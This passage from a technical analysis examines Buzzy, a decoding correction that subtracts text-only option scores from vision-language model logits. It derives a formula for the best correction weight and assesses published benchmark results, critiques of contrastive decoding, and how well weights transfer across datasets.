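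The measured saving is smaller than this suggests, presumably because other parts of the computation grow more slowly with length and each pass has fixed overhead. On an A100 graphics processor, ordinary decoding averaged 0.22 seconds per item, Buzzy 0.30, ICD 0.42 and VCD 0.45. Buzzy takes about 36% longer than ordinary decoding but 28% less time than ICD.

A more serious restriction is that Buzzy needs a score for every option in both passes, and some providers withhold these scores. Even a service that reports log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens may omit an option that scores badly without the figure. In the MMSci example, the omitted option could be the correct one.

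### Are the gains from contrastive decoding real?

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that VCD, ICD and a related method called SID do not reduce hallucination. SID makes its second prediction from the image tokens that receive the least attention. Much of the evidence for these methods comes from POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present in an image. Half of the correct answers are "yes".

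On one part of POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time. VCD raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another part, the model already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. The model mostly answers "no" when given a noisy image, so subtracting the noisy-image scores pushes the final answer toward "yes". Changing the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close raised accuracy on the first part further, to 89.6%.

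Their other objection concerns a filter that these methods use to discard options much less likely than the leading one. In one example, the model gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so it will be wrong 8.8% of the time if it samples its answer from these probabilities. A filter that requires at least a tenth of the leading probability sets the cutoff at 9.12% and removes "yes". The filter alone produced nearly all of VCD's gain for LLaVA-1.5-7B on two of three question sets, and a little over half on the third.

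Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* by examining the adjustment to each question. When LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly said that an object was present, VCD pushed it further toward "yes" 96.5% of the time. Adding the same constant to every question's "yes" score gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for ordinary decoding, and beat VCD, ICD and SID. A constant contains no information about any image, so this is strong evidence that the methods' gains on POPE come from changing the overall balance of answers.

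Zhang and colleagues identify a different problem with VCD, which declined to answer only 3 of 21,816 questions about photographs of food across nine models. Even when the prompt allowed the model to abstain, the noisy image made abstaining more attractive in the second pass, and the subtraction removed much of the preference for abstaining. Buzzy could have the same effect on an item with an option such as "cannot be determined". A model that can't see the figure has good reason to prefer that option, so the correction would penalize the option heavily even when it is correct.

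Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) partly defend contrastive decoding in *CONCOR*. They accept that overall scores can mislead, so they directly measure whether the subtraction helps the correct option relative to the wrong ones. In their main test, they show a model 2,000 photographs and ask which of five objects is present in each. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 71.1% with ordinary decoding, 69.2% with VCD, 77.5% with ICD and 81.5% with SID. A bias towards answering yes can't produce the gains from ICD and SID because the options are all objects.

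The defence doesn't extend to every method or model. VCD moved the comparison in the right direction on only 41.6% of the items. ICD lowered the accuracy of another model, InstructBLIP-7B, from 47.2% to 41.7% and was the weakest method in the Buzzy evaluation. The best contrast strength also depends on what the method subtracts. Raising it from 1 to 3 (equivalent to moving α from 0.5 to 0.75) improved ICD's accuracy with LLaVA-1.5-7B to 83.2% but reduced SID's to 77.2% and VCD's to 63.3%.

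Only some of this criticism applies to Buzzy. The objection about random choice doesn't, because the ordinary decoding in Roh and colleagues' comparison always picks the highest-scoring option. The objection about the balance of answers might, because a text-only score includes the model's preference for certain answer letters. Subtracting that preference could raise accuracy even if the model used the figure no better.

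Roh and colleagues argue that Buzzy does more than remove a preference for certain letters because it also improves results on MMBench, which rotates the options to control for position. That argument is weak because removing a letter preference can still raise accuracy when the options are rotated, even though rotation stops a model from benefiting from the preference. The comparison with ALC is better evidence, since with Qwen3.5-9B, ALC left accuracy on MMBench at 76.5%, while Buzzy raised it to 79.1%.

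A version of the constant test by Bendre and colleagues could show, with little extra work, where Buzzy's gains come from. An evaluator would subtract each letter's average text-only score across the benchmark instead of each item's own text-only scores. If accuracy rose as much as it does with Buzzy, the gains would come from letter preferences. If it rose much less, the preference for particular answer texts would be the more likely source.

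## Why the best weight depends on the data

Subtracting the text-only preference can improve a model's answers only if the model gives that preference too much influence. This follows from Bayes' rule, which describes how to combine existing beliefs with new evidence. If the text of an item consists of the question and the options, the probability that option c is correct satisfies

log P(c | text, figure) = log P(c | text) + log P(figure | c, text) + constant

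The first term on the right is the log prior, which reflects how likely the option is before anyone sees the figure. The second is the evidence from the figure, which is largest for the option that makes the figure most likely. The constant is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

If a model's logits equal this sum, its top option is the one most likely to be correct. A correction that changes the answer therefore picks an option that is no more likely to be correct, so expected accuracy cannot rise. Suppose the text makes A four times as likely as B, while the figure is three times as likely to appear if B is correct. Together they favour A by four to three, so A is correct on 57% of such items. A correction weight of 0.5 reduces the text's four-to-one ratio to its square root, two to one. The model then favours B by three to two, and accuracy on these items drops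 from 57% to 43%.

Real models don't combine evidence this well. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) tested four vision-language models on 2,765 questions, each with an image that supported one answer and a short passage that supported another. The study measured each model's preference between the two answers with the question alone, with the passage, with the image and with both. Adding the separate contributions without weights, as Bayes' rule requires if the two sources are independent, explained 48% to 72% of the variation in the combined preference. Giving the passage and the image their own weights raised this to between 69% and 86%. The models seem to add up their evidence but give some of it too much or too little weight.

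*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) tested models on estimates of length, location, distance and duration. Capable models behaved consistently with Bayes' rule, but some failed to adopt robust strategies despite being very accurate.

### A formula for the best weight

A simple model, made up here for illustration and not fitted to any benchmark, shows what the best weight depends on. Let t be the list of text-only logits for an item, and e the log-likelihood evidence that the figure provides for each option. Suppose the model's logits with the figure are

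m = a·t + k·e

and the true log prior is r·t. By Bayes' rule, the ideal score is r·t + e. The corrected score is

m − α·t = (a − α)·t + k·e

This ranks the options in the ideal order if it is a positive multiple of the ideal score. The evidence from the figure is already multiplied by k, so the text must be as well. That requires a − α = k·r, which gives the best weight:

α* = a − k·r

Here a is the share of the text-only preference that remains in the model's scores when the figure is present. The strength of the model's response to the figure is k, where 1 means that the model gives the evidence the right amount of influence. How much the text-only preference should count is r, which is 1 if the preference is as reliable as it looks, 0 if it carries no information about the correct answer, and negative if it is misleading.

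In March, Roh and colleagues attributed the variation in the best weight to differences in the degree of choice-induced bias across fields. The formula suggests a slightly different reason. Buzzy measures the text-only preference for each item and subtracts an amount proportional to it, so a stronger preference doesn't by itself require a larger weight. The weight needs to change if the preference becomes more or less reliable, or if the model combines text and figures differently.

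Economists use a similar equation, from David Grether, to study how people update their beliefs. It gives separate weights to the prior and to new evidence, with 1 as the correct value for each. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) reports average weights of 0.681 for the prior and 2.196 for the evidence. The formula then gives α* = 0.681 − 2.196, or about −1.5, so correcting these people's judgments would require adding more of the prior. Such weights can also change with circumstances. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), Chan, Charness and colleagues showed participants a grid of black and white squares, then gave them an imperfect clue about the colour of one square. Participants relied less on the grid and more on the clue when they had seen the grid for a quarter of a second instead of up to 30 seconds.

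### One item in two fields

Suppose a = 0.9, k = 1, and an item has two options. The text-only logits favour A by 2, and the figure favours B by 1. The item could come from a field where the text-only preference is nearly uninformative (r = 0.1) or fairly informative (r = 0.6).

| | r = 0.1 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's lead for A before correction | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lead that A deserves | −0.8 | 0.2 |
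| Probability that A is correct | 31% | 55% |
| Best weight | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Lead for A with a weight of 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Any weight above the item's flip threshold of 0.4 changes the answer to B, so a weight of 0.5 gives B in both fields. B is the better choice where r = 0.1 but the worse one where r = 0.6.

The logits from both passes are identical in the two fields, so an evaluator can't tell from this item's scores which answer is better. The evaluator would need to know how often text-only preferences like this one are right in each field, which requires items with known answers.

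A fixed weight can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy in one field. If a benchmark contained equal numbers of these items from each field, a weight of 0.5 would raise expected accuracy from 43% to 57% overall, but lower it from 55% to 45% in one of the fields.

A slightly wrong weight often lowers accuracy only a little. In the field where r = 0.6, using 0.5 instead of 0.3 changes the answer only on items with flip thresholds between those two values. If A's text-only lead is 2, A has a 50% to 60% chance of being correct on these items, so switching to B lowers expected accuracy by at most 20 points per item. With a text-only lead of 6, the loss can reach 54 points. The smaller losses may help explain why accuracy tends to change gradually as researchers vary α, even when the best value differs between datasets.

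### What can change the three numbers

The best evidence that r varies comes from Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*. They derived the special case in which a and k are both 1, so the best weight is 1 − r. They tested this with BLIP, an image-captioning model. They scored each caption by taking the probability of generating it from the image and dividing that by the α-th power of its probability without a meaningful image.

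On the benchmark ARO-Flickr, the wrong captions are scrambled versions of the correct one, such as "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water". A preference for natural English therefore helps the model choose correctly, and BLIP picked the correct caption 99.1% of the time when given random noise instead of the image. With the real image, it scored 99.5% without subtraction and 44.5% with a weight of 1. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 object names to choose from, a tuned weight of 0.67 raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.0%.

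Two other benchmarks, Winoground and EqBen, pair two images with two captions, so each caption is correct once and wrong once. The text-only preference therefore carries no information about which caption is correct, so r is zero and the formula reduces to α* = a. The tuned weights were 0.855 and 0.992, both close to 1, as expected if BLIP's text-only preference mostly persisted when given an image.

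Since the same model produced such different weights, the benchmarks must account for much of the variation. The weights don't apply directly to Buzzy, because Lin and colleagues scored the full text of each caption without listing the alternatives, but the same reasoning applies to scientific figures. The best weight is low when a benchmark's distractors are easy to spot, because a text-only preference should then count. It is higher when the benchmark's creators chose distractors that sound as plausible as the correct answer.

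Overconfidence also lowers r. For example, a model that isn't shown the figure might give one of two options a probability of 90% when that option is correct only 60% of the time. The model's lead is 2.20 logits, but a lead that matched its accuracy would be 0.41, so r is about 0.18. A model can therefore be right more than half the time without the figure and still benefit from a large correction.

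The formula finds the weight with the highest accuracy, which isn't always the weight that makes a model rely most on the figure. On ARO-Flickr, leaving the text-only preference in place gives nearly perfect scores, but those scores are little evidence that the model understands images. A researcher who wanted to measure how well a model reads figures might reasonably accept a lower score to remove the preference.

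The value of *a* seems to depend on the model. In one analysis, Barua and colleagues estimated how strongly a model's preference from the question alone still contributed once the model also had the passage and the image. It contributed at close to full strength in three of the four models, including GLM-4.6V-Flash, but at only 0.53 to 0.66 of full strength in Qwen3.5-4B. Buzzy's evaluation includes both GLM and Qwen. If these values applied there, a weight of 0.5 would remove about half of the text-only preference in GLM and 76% to 94% of it in Qwen. This is only a rough guide, because Barua and colleagues' prompts included a conflicting passage and didn't list the options.

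A model's response to evidence can also vary with the dataset. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the passage 1.06 times the weight of the image on questions about documents and 1.45 times on questions about everyday photographs. But the weights were fairly stable within a dataset. Barua and colleagues first estimated them by blurring images and replacing words in the passages, then tested them on images with blacked-out pixels and passages with vaguer wording. The original weights predicted the models' preferences almost as well as newly fitted ones. This suggests that one correction weight for each model and dataset may be enough, without adjusting it for every change in image quality.

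The size of the relevant detail can also affect k. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, studied images that contradict what a model expects, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They cut out the unexpected object, pasted it back at half its size, and tested four models on the edited images. The lead of the answer supported by the image fell by 0.60 to 1.08 logits, although the content of the image hadn't changed. Some models also shrink every image to 224 or 336 pixels, which could make the fine print in a scientific figure unreadable. A field whose figures have many small panels may therefore have a lower k than one that uses single large photographs.

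When r is positive, a lower k raises the best weight, α*. The model gives the figure too little influence, so the text must also lose influence to restore the balance. With a = 0.9 and r = 0.6, halving k from 1 to 0.5 raises α* from 0.3 to 0.6. If r is only 0.1, the same change raises α* from 0.8 to 0.85.

### Why the projection doesn't give the best weight

Roh and colleagues' projection, which splits the mean-centred logits into βt and a remainder, might seem to offer a way to estimate the weight without an answer key. In the illustrative model,

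β = a + k × (e · t) / (t · t)

So β equals a only when the figure's evidence is unrelated to the text-only preference. Take three options with text-only logits of 1, 0 and −1, and again let a = 0.9 and k = 1. If the figure adds one logit of evidence for the first option, β is 1.4. If it adds the same evidence for the middle option, β is 0.9, and for the last option it is 0.4. The text-only preference has the same weight, a, in all three cases, but β changes with how far the evidence happens to agree or disagree with that preference.

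With only two options, the projection can't separate anything, because both lists of centred logits lie on the same line and the remainder is always zero. In the worked item above, β is 0.4, the same as the flip threshold, even though a is 0.9.

Using a benchmark's average β as the correction weight wouldn't solve the problem. If the text-only preference is often right, the figure will tend to support the same option, which raises β. But a reliable text-only preference also means a high r and a low best weight, so an evaluator could subtract more on benchmarks where the best weight is lower.

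With an answer key, there is no need to estimate a, k and r separately. The ideal score can also be written as

r·t + e = (m − α*·t) / k

A regression that predicts the correct option from m and t would therefore have a coefficient of 1/k on m and −α*/k on t. The best weight, α*, is the coefficient on t divided by the coefficient on m, with the sign reversed.

### Corrected and harmed cases

Roh and colleagues examined the answers that the correction changed for Qwen3.5-4B, either from wrong to right (corrected cases) or from right to wrong (harmed cases). Their visual evidence margin, shown in the table, measures how much the figure supports the correct answer beyond what the text supports.

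| | MAC | SciFIBench | MMSci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only answer right, corrected cases (%) | 10.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Text-only answer right, harmed cases (%) | 73.3 | 73.9 | 79.8 |
| Visual evidence margin, corrected cases | 2.09 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Visual evidence margin, harmed cases | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.19 |

They conclude that the correction helps when the text-only preference is misleading and hurts when it already points to the right answer. This agrees with the formula, since a preference that is usually right has a high r and calls for a small correction weight. However, much of the contrast between the two cases follows from how the correction works.

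The correct option can overtake a wrong answer only if the wrong answer has the higher text-only score, so the first row of the table should be exactly zero. It is zero on SciFIBench but not on the other two benchmarks. The most likely explanation is that some of the uncorrected answers came from a different procedure, such as reading the model's written reply instead of comparing letter logits.

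The MAC percentages match 3 of 29 corrected cases and 11 of 15 harmed ones. The difference between 29 corrected and 15 harmed cases is 14, which also matches the published gain of 4.3 points on 327 questions. With only 15 harmed cases, the 73.3% is quite uncertain.

The second row is more informative, but chance alone would produce a fairly high percentage. In a harmed case, the correct option must have a higher text-only score than the wrong option that replaces it. If the text-only ranking were otherwise random, the correct option would still come first in 50% of harmed cases with four options and 40% with five. The observed percentages are well above these, but some of the gap is expected because the model chose the correct option when it saw the figure, and its answers with and without the figure often agree. The visual evidence margins have a similar problem, since an option can overtake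 the original answer only if the figure moved the comparison in its favour.

The table therefore can't show whether 0.5 is too high or too low for a benchmark. A better test would use items with flip thresholds close to 0.5. According to the illustrative model, if 0.5 is the best weight, the two competing options on these items should be equally likely to be correct. If more of these answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right, the weight is too high.

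### Letter preferences and the scale of the logits

The letter and text preferences in a text-only score may need different weights. If a benchmark spreads its correct answers evenly over the letters, r is zero for the letter preference, so the best weight for that preference is a. With a = 0.9, k = 1 and an r of 0.6 for the option texts, the best weights are 0.9 for letters and 0.3 for texts. A single weight of 0.5 would leave almost half of the letter preference and remove too much of the text preference.

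The effect of a letter preference on accuracy also differs between benchmarks. On MAC, each of the four letters is correct for 22% to 27% of the items, according to Roh and colleagues' counts. MMSci is less balanced, and its items have between 2 and 26 options. Among the 762 items with at least five options, the correct answer is E or later only 27% of the time, compared with about 45% if correct answers were spread evenly across the options. A preference for early letters is therefore partly justified on MMSci, and removing it can lower accuracy.

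The counts also change how to interpret Molmo's very low macro-F1 on MMSci. No letter is correct on more than 26% of the items, so Molmo can't have reached 31.6% accuracy by choosing one letter almost every time, although its macro-F1 seemed to suggest this. Twelve of the sixteen letters in the answer key are rare, and a model that never gets them right scores zero on each, which lowers its macro-F1.

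A difference in logit scale between models does not change the ranking if it applies equally to both passes, because the correction scales by the same factor. A problem arises when the scale differs between the two passes, for instance because the model becomes more confident without the figure. If the text-only logits double while the logits with the figure stay the same, the best weight halves.

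### Limits of the model

The formula assumes that text and figure contribute additively to the logits. Vankadaru and DuTell tested a related assumption by blurring images or adding noise and measuring how strongly each model preferred the expected answer without the image. In 11 of 13 analyses, any interaction between image clarity and this preference stayed within a preset limit. But the two factors together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in which answer won (measured as deviance on held-out items). The estimated weights also varied about as much between random splits of the items as between models, so a best weight estimated from a small sample could be unreliable.

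These results are compatible with the much better predictions by Barua and colleagues, who measured the evidence in each image by the model's response to it. Vankadaru and DuTell used only the amount of blur or noise. An additive rule can work well if one knows how much evidence each image provides, but image quality alone is a poor measure of that.

Some models may not be additive at all. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) measures how the logits of particular words change when researchers obscure a video's sound, its picture or both. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, the median interaction between obscuring the sound and obscuring the picture was 19.32 logits, compared with 3.46 and 3.67 in two other models. Obscuring both raised the median logit of the target words from 106.75 to 129.38. A shift that affects every word equally would cancel out when options are compared, so these figures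 probably overstate the problem for multiple-choice tests.

The formula also doesn't account for misreading. If a model mistakes one curve in a graph for another, the supposed evidence from the figure can favour a wrong option, and subtracting the text-only preference gives that mistake more influence. Suppose a = 0.9, k = 1 and r = 0.6, but the model misreads figures so often that its response to them is 1.5 times as strong as it should be. The best weight then falls from 0.3 to zero. Two models might therefore have the same low accuracy in a field but need different corrections, larger for one that responds too weakly to figures and smaller for one that often misreads them.

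## What the published tests show about transfer

A fixed weight of 0.5 helps on a wide range of data. In the September evaluation, Roh and colleagues found gains over ordinary decoding that were significant at the 5% level in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark. Twelve of these gains remain significant after a strict correction for 25 comparisons (p < 0.002). Those twelve occur in all five models on MMSci and four on MMBench, but in only one model on each of the other benchmarks. MMSci and MMBench are the largest benchmarks, so the others may have too few items to confirm a gain of similar size.

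A weight of 0.5 can beat ordinary decoding without being the best weight for each dataset. Finding the best weights requires testing several on each benchmark separately, as the researchers did in March with Qwen3.5-4B.

### The March sweep

The researchers tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 on the three scientific benchmarks. The table shows the accuracy (%) for the three middle weights, which include the best-performing weight for each benchmark.

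| Benchmark | Items | No correction | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 327 | 69.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 | **74.6** |
| SciFIBench | 1,000 | 46.2 | **49.0** | 48.7 | 48.3 |
| MMSci | 3,711 | 38.8 | 42.1 | 43.4 | **44.5** |

These results allow a simple test of transfer. Suppose an evaluator tunes the weight on one benchmark and then uses it on another. The next table shows how many fewer correct answers this would give than the best weight for the second benchmark.

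| Weight | MAC | SciFIBench | MMSci |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (best for SciFIBench) | 2 | 0 | 88 |
| 0.5 (default) | 2 | 3 | 38 |
| 0.7 (best for MAC and MMSci) | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Using SciFIBench's best weight on MMSci lowers accuracy by 2.37 percentage points compared with MMSci's own best weight. Using MMSci's best weight on SciFIBench lowers it by only 0.7 points. On MMSci, the best weight gives 209 more correct answers than no correction, the default weight gives 171 more, and SciFIBench's weight gives 121 more. The mismatched weight therefore still helps, but its improvement is about 40% smaller than the best weight's.

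The default weight loses much less. Averaged over the three benchmarks, it gains 3.8 points over ordinary decoding, while using the best weight for each benchmark gains 4.4.

### How much of this is chance

A difference of two or three items on MAC or SciFIBench means very little. Judging the larger differences requires an estimate of how many answers switch between right and wrong as the weight increases, because when many answers switch in both directions, chance alone can produce a sizeable net difference.

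The published p-values allow a rough estimate of how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong, because in McNemar's test the p-value and the net gain together determine both numbers. By this estimate, raising the correction weight from 0 to 0.5 for Qwen3.5-4B corrected about 344 answers on MMSci and made about 173 right answers wrong. On SciFIBench, it corrected about 71 and made about 46 wrong.

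If the number of changed answers grows steadily with the weight, raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.7 would change about 415 answers on MMSci and 95 on SciFIBench. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, the standard error of the net difference would be the square root of the number of changes, or about 20 items on MMSci and 10 on SciFIBench.

The 88-item difference on MMSci is therefore more than four standard errors from zero, so this model almost certainly does better on MMSci with a weight of 0.7 than with 0.3. The 38-item difference between 0.5 and 0.7 is about 2.6 standard errors from zero, which is reasonably good evidence that the default is too low for MMSci. The 7-item difference on SciFIBench is well within chance, and the true best weight for that benchmark could be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

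Transfer depends on whether the same change in weight affects the two benchmarks differently. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the score by 2.4 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 0.7 on the other, a gap of 3.1 points with a standard error of about 1.1. This suggests a real difference, but the comparison uses these two weights because scores peaked there, which exaggerates the gap somewhat.

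Picking the weight that scores highest on the test items also exaggerates the benefit of tuning. If five weights were equally good, one would still score highest by chance, and its lead would tend to shrink on new items. The default doesn't have this problem in the March results, because the researchers chose it to match other methods and not for its score, so the 0.6-point gap between it and the best weights is probably an overestimate. An evaluator could get a fairer figure by choosing the weight on half of each benchmark and scoring it on the other half.

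### A different measure, a different best weight

Macro-F1 on MMSci peaks at a weight of 0.3, not 0.7. By that measure, SciFIBench's best weight would also be the best for MMSci, and losing 88 correct answers would count as an improvement.

Accuracy and macro-F1 can peak at different weights if a larger weight helps on common answer letters but hurts on MMSci's many rare ones. A few items with rare letters can noticeably change macro-F1, so its peak at 0.3 may be less reliable than the peak in accuracy. Still, the best weight for a dataset can depend on the measure even when the model and items stay the same, so a claim about the best weight is incomplete without the measure.

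The sweep also gives little support to the idea that the best weight simply depends on how closely a model follows the text. On their project page, Roh and colleagues compare Qwen3.5-4B's answer probabilities with and without the figure, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets of probabilities are proportional. For wrong answers, the similarity is 0.72 on MAC, 0.83 on SciFIBench and 0.88 on MMSci. MAC shares the highest best weight with MMSci, but it should have the lowest if higher similarity called for a larger weight. MAC's peak depends on two items, however, so this is only weak evidence against the idea.

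### The jump on MAC

In MAC's results, the smallest weight, 0.1, raises accuracy from 69.72% to 74.01%, a gain of 14 items. Oddly, increasing the weight further, up to 0.5, adds nothing.

A weight of 0.1 can correct an answer only if the figure has already removed more than 90% of the lead the wrong option had from the text alone. MAC could have a cluster of such near-ties, but they probably don't account for all of the gain.

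More worryingly, the uncorrected answers may have come from a different procedure, such as reading the model's written reply. This would also explain the few corrected cases on MAC that the subtraction could not have produced, and it would mean that part of the gain came from the change of procedure.

For Qwen3.5-9B on MAC, the published p-value of 0.4531 and the gain of three items match five answers changing from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. That is a total of seven changes, compared with 44 for the smaller 4B model. The 4B model may be less certain of its answers, but a difference this large could also come from how the researchers obtained its baseline.

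For ordinary decoding with Qwen3.5-9B on MMSci, the project page lists a macro-F1 score of 27.34 in one table and 29.05 in another, with identical accuracy. The ratio between the scores is almost exactly 16 to 17, and MMSci's answer key uses 16 letters, so the lower score seems to include a seventeenth category that scored zero. Unreadable written replies would create such a category, but so would a letter that the model chose and that is never the correct answer.

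In the code's documentation, Roh and colleagues describe one evaluation script, which scores every option with and without the figure through a standard model-serving interface, but they don't explain how they obtained the ordinary answers. The cause of the jump is therefore unclear, though running the same script with a weight of zero would easily settle it. A result of 69.7% on MAC would mean that a very light correction caused the jump, while a result of about 74% would mean that the correction did almost nothing on MAC up to a weight of 0.5.

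A faulty baseline would affect the size of the gain over ordinary decoding, and perhaps the estimated number of changed answers. It would not affect comparisons between nonzero weights, so the transfer calculation would still hold.

### Gains by scientific field

The March sweep varied the weight by benchmark, not by scientific field. MAC, SciFIBench and MMSci differ in their images, distractors and number of options, and each covers several fields, so a difference between SciFIBench and MMSci can't show that biology needs a different weight from physics.

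Roh and colleagues report accuracy by field, but only at a weight of 0.5 and with Qwen3.5-9B instead of the model in the March sweep. The table shows their MMSci results. ALC, which corrects for letter and position preferences, helps in interpreting them.

| Category | Items | Ordinary (%) | ALC (%) | Buzzy (%) | Buzzy's gain (points) | Buzzy's gain (items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological sciences | 2,062 | 44.2 | 46.0 | 51.2 | 6.9 | 143 |
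| Physical sciences | 1,039 | 50.0 | 47.9 | 53.6 | 3.7 | 38 |
| Health sciences | 330 | 49.1 | 48.5 | 53.0 | 3.9 | 13 |
| Earth and environmental sciences | 246 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 54.5 | 4.5 | 11 |
| Scientific community and society | 34 | 32.4 | 26.5 | 41.2 | 8.8 | 3 |

The largest percentage gain came from three more correct answers in the category with only 34 items. Each item there accounts for almost three percentage points, so the gain provides almost no evidence about the field.

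The gap between the biological and physical sciences is more credible. Estimated as before, the correction switched about one answer in ten from right to wrong or the reverse. If that rate was similar in both fields, the gap of 3.3 points has a standard error of about 1.2. The model's accuracy before correction was also nearly six points lower on the biological items, so there were more errors to correct.

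Letter preferences may explain part of the gap. ALC raised accuracy by 1.8 points in the biological sciences but lowered it by 2.0 points in the physical sciences. Since ALC doesn't target the wording of the options, the two groups of items seem to differ in how much a letter preference helps or hurts. Buzzy also removes some of the letter preference.

Even a reliable difference in gains wouldn't show the best weight for each field. One field might gain seven points at 0.5, its best weight, while another gains four at 0.5 but would gain six at 0.8. The field with the smaller gain at 0.5 would then have the larger best weight.

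SciFIBench has finer divisions but fewer items in each. The correction gained one or two items in each of the seven fields outside computer science. Within computer science, it gained 19 items overall but lost one in cryptography, one in networking and two in systems and control, which have 25 items each. None of these losses is distinguishable from chance.

A correction weight of 0.5 may be too large for some material, and the clearest sign comes from MMBench, which is not one of the scientific benchmarks. At that weight, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on 219 questions about physical properties fell from 70.3% to 64.4%, a net loss of 13 correct answers. On 172 questions about social relations, its accuracy rose from 62.2% to 74.4%. VCD left accuracy on physical properties almost unchanged at 69.9%, and ALC raised it slightly.

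General knowledge plausibly helps more with the properties of objects than with the relationship between the people in a particular photograph. The text-only preference would then be more reliable for physical properties, and the formula for the best weight would give a smaller correction. But these are the extremes of 20 categories, where some large swings are likely by chance, and the researchers did not publish results for them at other weights. Testing several weights within each category would show whether a smaller correction avoids the loss.

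### From the March warning to the September default

In March, Roh and colleagues listed the static weight among the method's limitations. The September version omits it and lists only two limitations: the method needs access to the model's scores, and it works only on the final scores, so it can't show how the bias develops inside the model.

The September version also contains a much broader sweep of five weights across five models and five benchmarks. Its main figure averages the results for each weight over all 25 model-benchmark pairs. Weights from 0.3 to 0.7 performed similarly, and 0.5 was best, with an accuracy of 57.84% and a macro-F1 of 53.56. At 0.9, macro-F1 fell to 50.81 and accuracy fell to 55.57%, which is still about a point above ordinary decoding.

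This is good evidence that 0.5 is a sensible default when an evaluator must choose a single weight. The researchers also have a fair reason not to tune the weight in their main experiments. If they tuned Buzzy for each dataset but left VCD and ICD at their standard settings, part of any advantage would come from the tuning.

The average doesn't answer the March warning, though, because it can't show whether individual datasets have different best weights. Suppose accuracy on benchmark i follows a simple curve with its peak at α_i:

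accuracy_i(α) = peak_i − c × (α − α_i)²

Here c measures how quickly accuracy falls on either side of the peak. If c is the same for every benchmark, the average over benchmarks is

average(α) = mean peak − c × (α − mean of α_i)² − c × variance of α_i

The average curve has the same shape as the individual curves and peaks at the mean of their best weights. The spread of those weights appears only in the last term, which lowers the whole curve by a constant. A reader who sees only the average can't tell whether the curve is lower because the best weights vary or because the benchmarks are slightly harder. For example, ten datasets that all peak at 0.5 would produce the same shape as five that peak at 0.3 and five that peak at 0.7.

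The September results fit this kind of curve fairly well. The drop of 2.27 points between 0.5 and 0.9 gives c = 2.27 / 0.16, or about 14. The curve then predicts an average of 54.3% without correction, close to the actual 54.5%.

With this value of c, the formula gives a rough estimate of the points lost by using a fixed weight. If the best weights had a standard deviation of 0.2 around a mean of 0.5, using 0.5 everywhere would lose an average of 14.2 × 0.04, or about 0.6 points. A dataset with a best weight of 0.9 would lose 2.3 points. The 0.6-point estimate is similar to the average loss in the March results, but three benchmarks and one model are too few to conclude much from the agreement.

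The average also combines differences between models with differences between datasets. For Qwen3.5-4B on the three scientific benchmarks alone, the March results average 55.4% at a weight of 0.5 and 55.8% at 0.7, so the best single weight overall was not quite the best for this model on scientific figures. In September, the researchers judged the fixed weight good enough on average, but they still held the idea behind the March warning. They wrote that models retain text-only preferences to different degrees and respond differently to stronger correction.

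### Evidence from other contrastive decoders

BLIP's tuned weights and the *CONCOR* tests show that the best strength can depend on the benchmark and on what the method subtracts. Other contrastive decoders give some indirect evidence about how sensitive results are to the weight. They usually use a strength of 1, which corresponds to 0.5 on Buzzy's scale.

The closest parallel comes from audio. *Adaptive Perturbation Selection for Contrastive Audio Decoding* (Grace, Huo and Wang, 2026) tests models that answer yes-or-no questions about recordings. One of its corrections subtracts the scores the model gives without the recording, much as Buzzy subtracts the scores without the figure. Grace, Huo and Wang varied the strength from 0 to 2, which is 0 to 0.67 on Buzzy's scale. With this correction, accuracy improved up to a strength of about 1 and then levelled off. The same happened when they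 subtracted scores from a very noisy recording or a narrow band of its frequencies.

Two other altered recordings lowered accuracy at every strength, so the best strength for them was zero. One looped a short segment from the middle, and the other kept only part of the sound's structure. A default strength of 1 is therefore reasonable only if the subtracted scores mostly contain something worth removing.

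The benefit of a fixed strength also varied by task. With a strength of 1, subtracting the scores the model gave without the recording changed the accuracy of Audio Flamingo 3, one of the two models, as follows.

| Task | Without correction (%) | With correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is a given sound present? | 69.5 | 73.1 |
| In what order do sounds occur? | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| Which attributes belong to which sound? | 56.0 | 55.5 |
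| Mixed questions (Clotho-AQA) | 82.6 | 82.1 |

For questions about order, subtracting the scores for a reversed recording worked much better, reaching 81.4% accuracy. At the same strength, changing what was subtracted made a difference of 4.7 points, more than any change of weight between 0.3 and 0.7 made in the March sweep.

Part of the audio gain comes from correcting the balance between "yes" and "no" answers, as with VCD on POPE. On the balanced test of whether a sound is present, the other model, Qwen2-Audio, answered "yes" 21 percentage points too often. Subtracting the scores the model gives without the recording cut this excess to 1.8 points and raised accuracy from 67.9% to 72.4%. A correction strength of 1 may suit a strong preference for "yes" but not a preference among four scientific captions.

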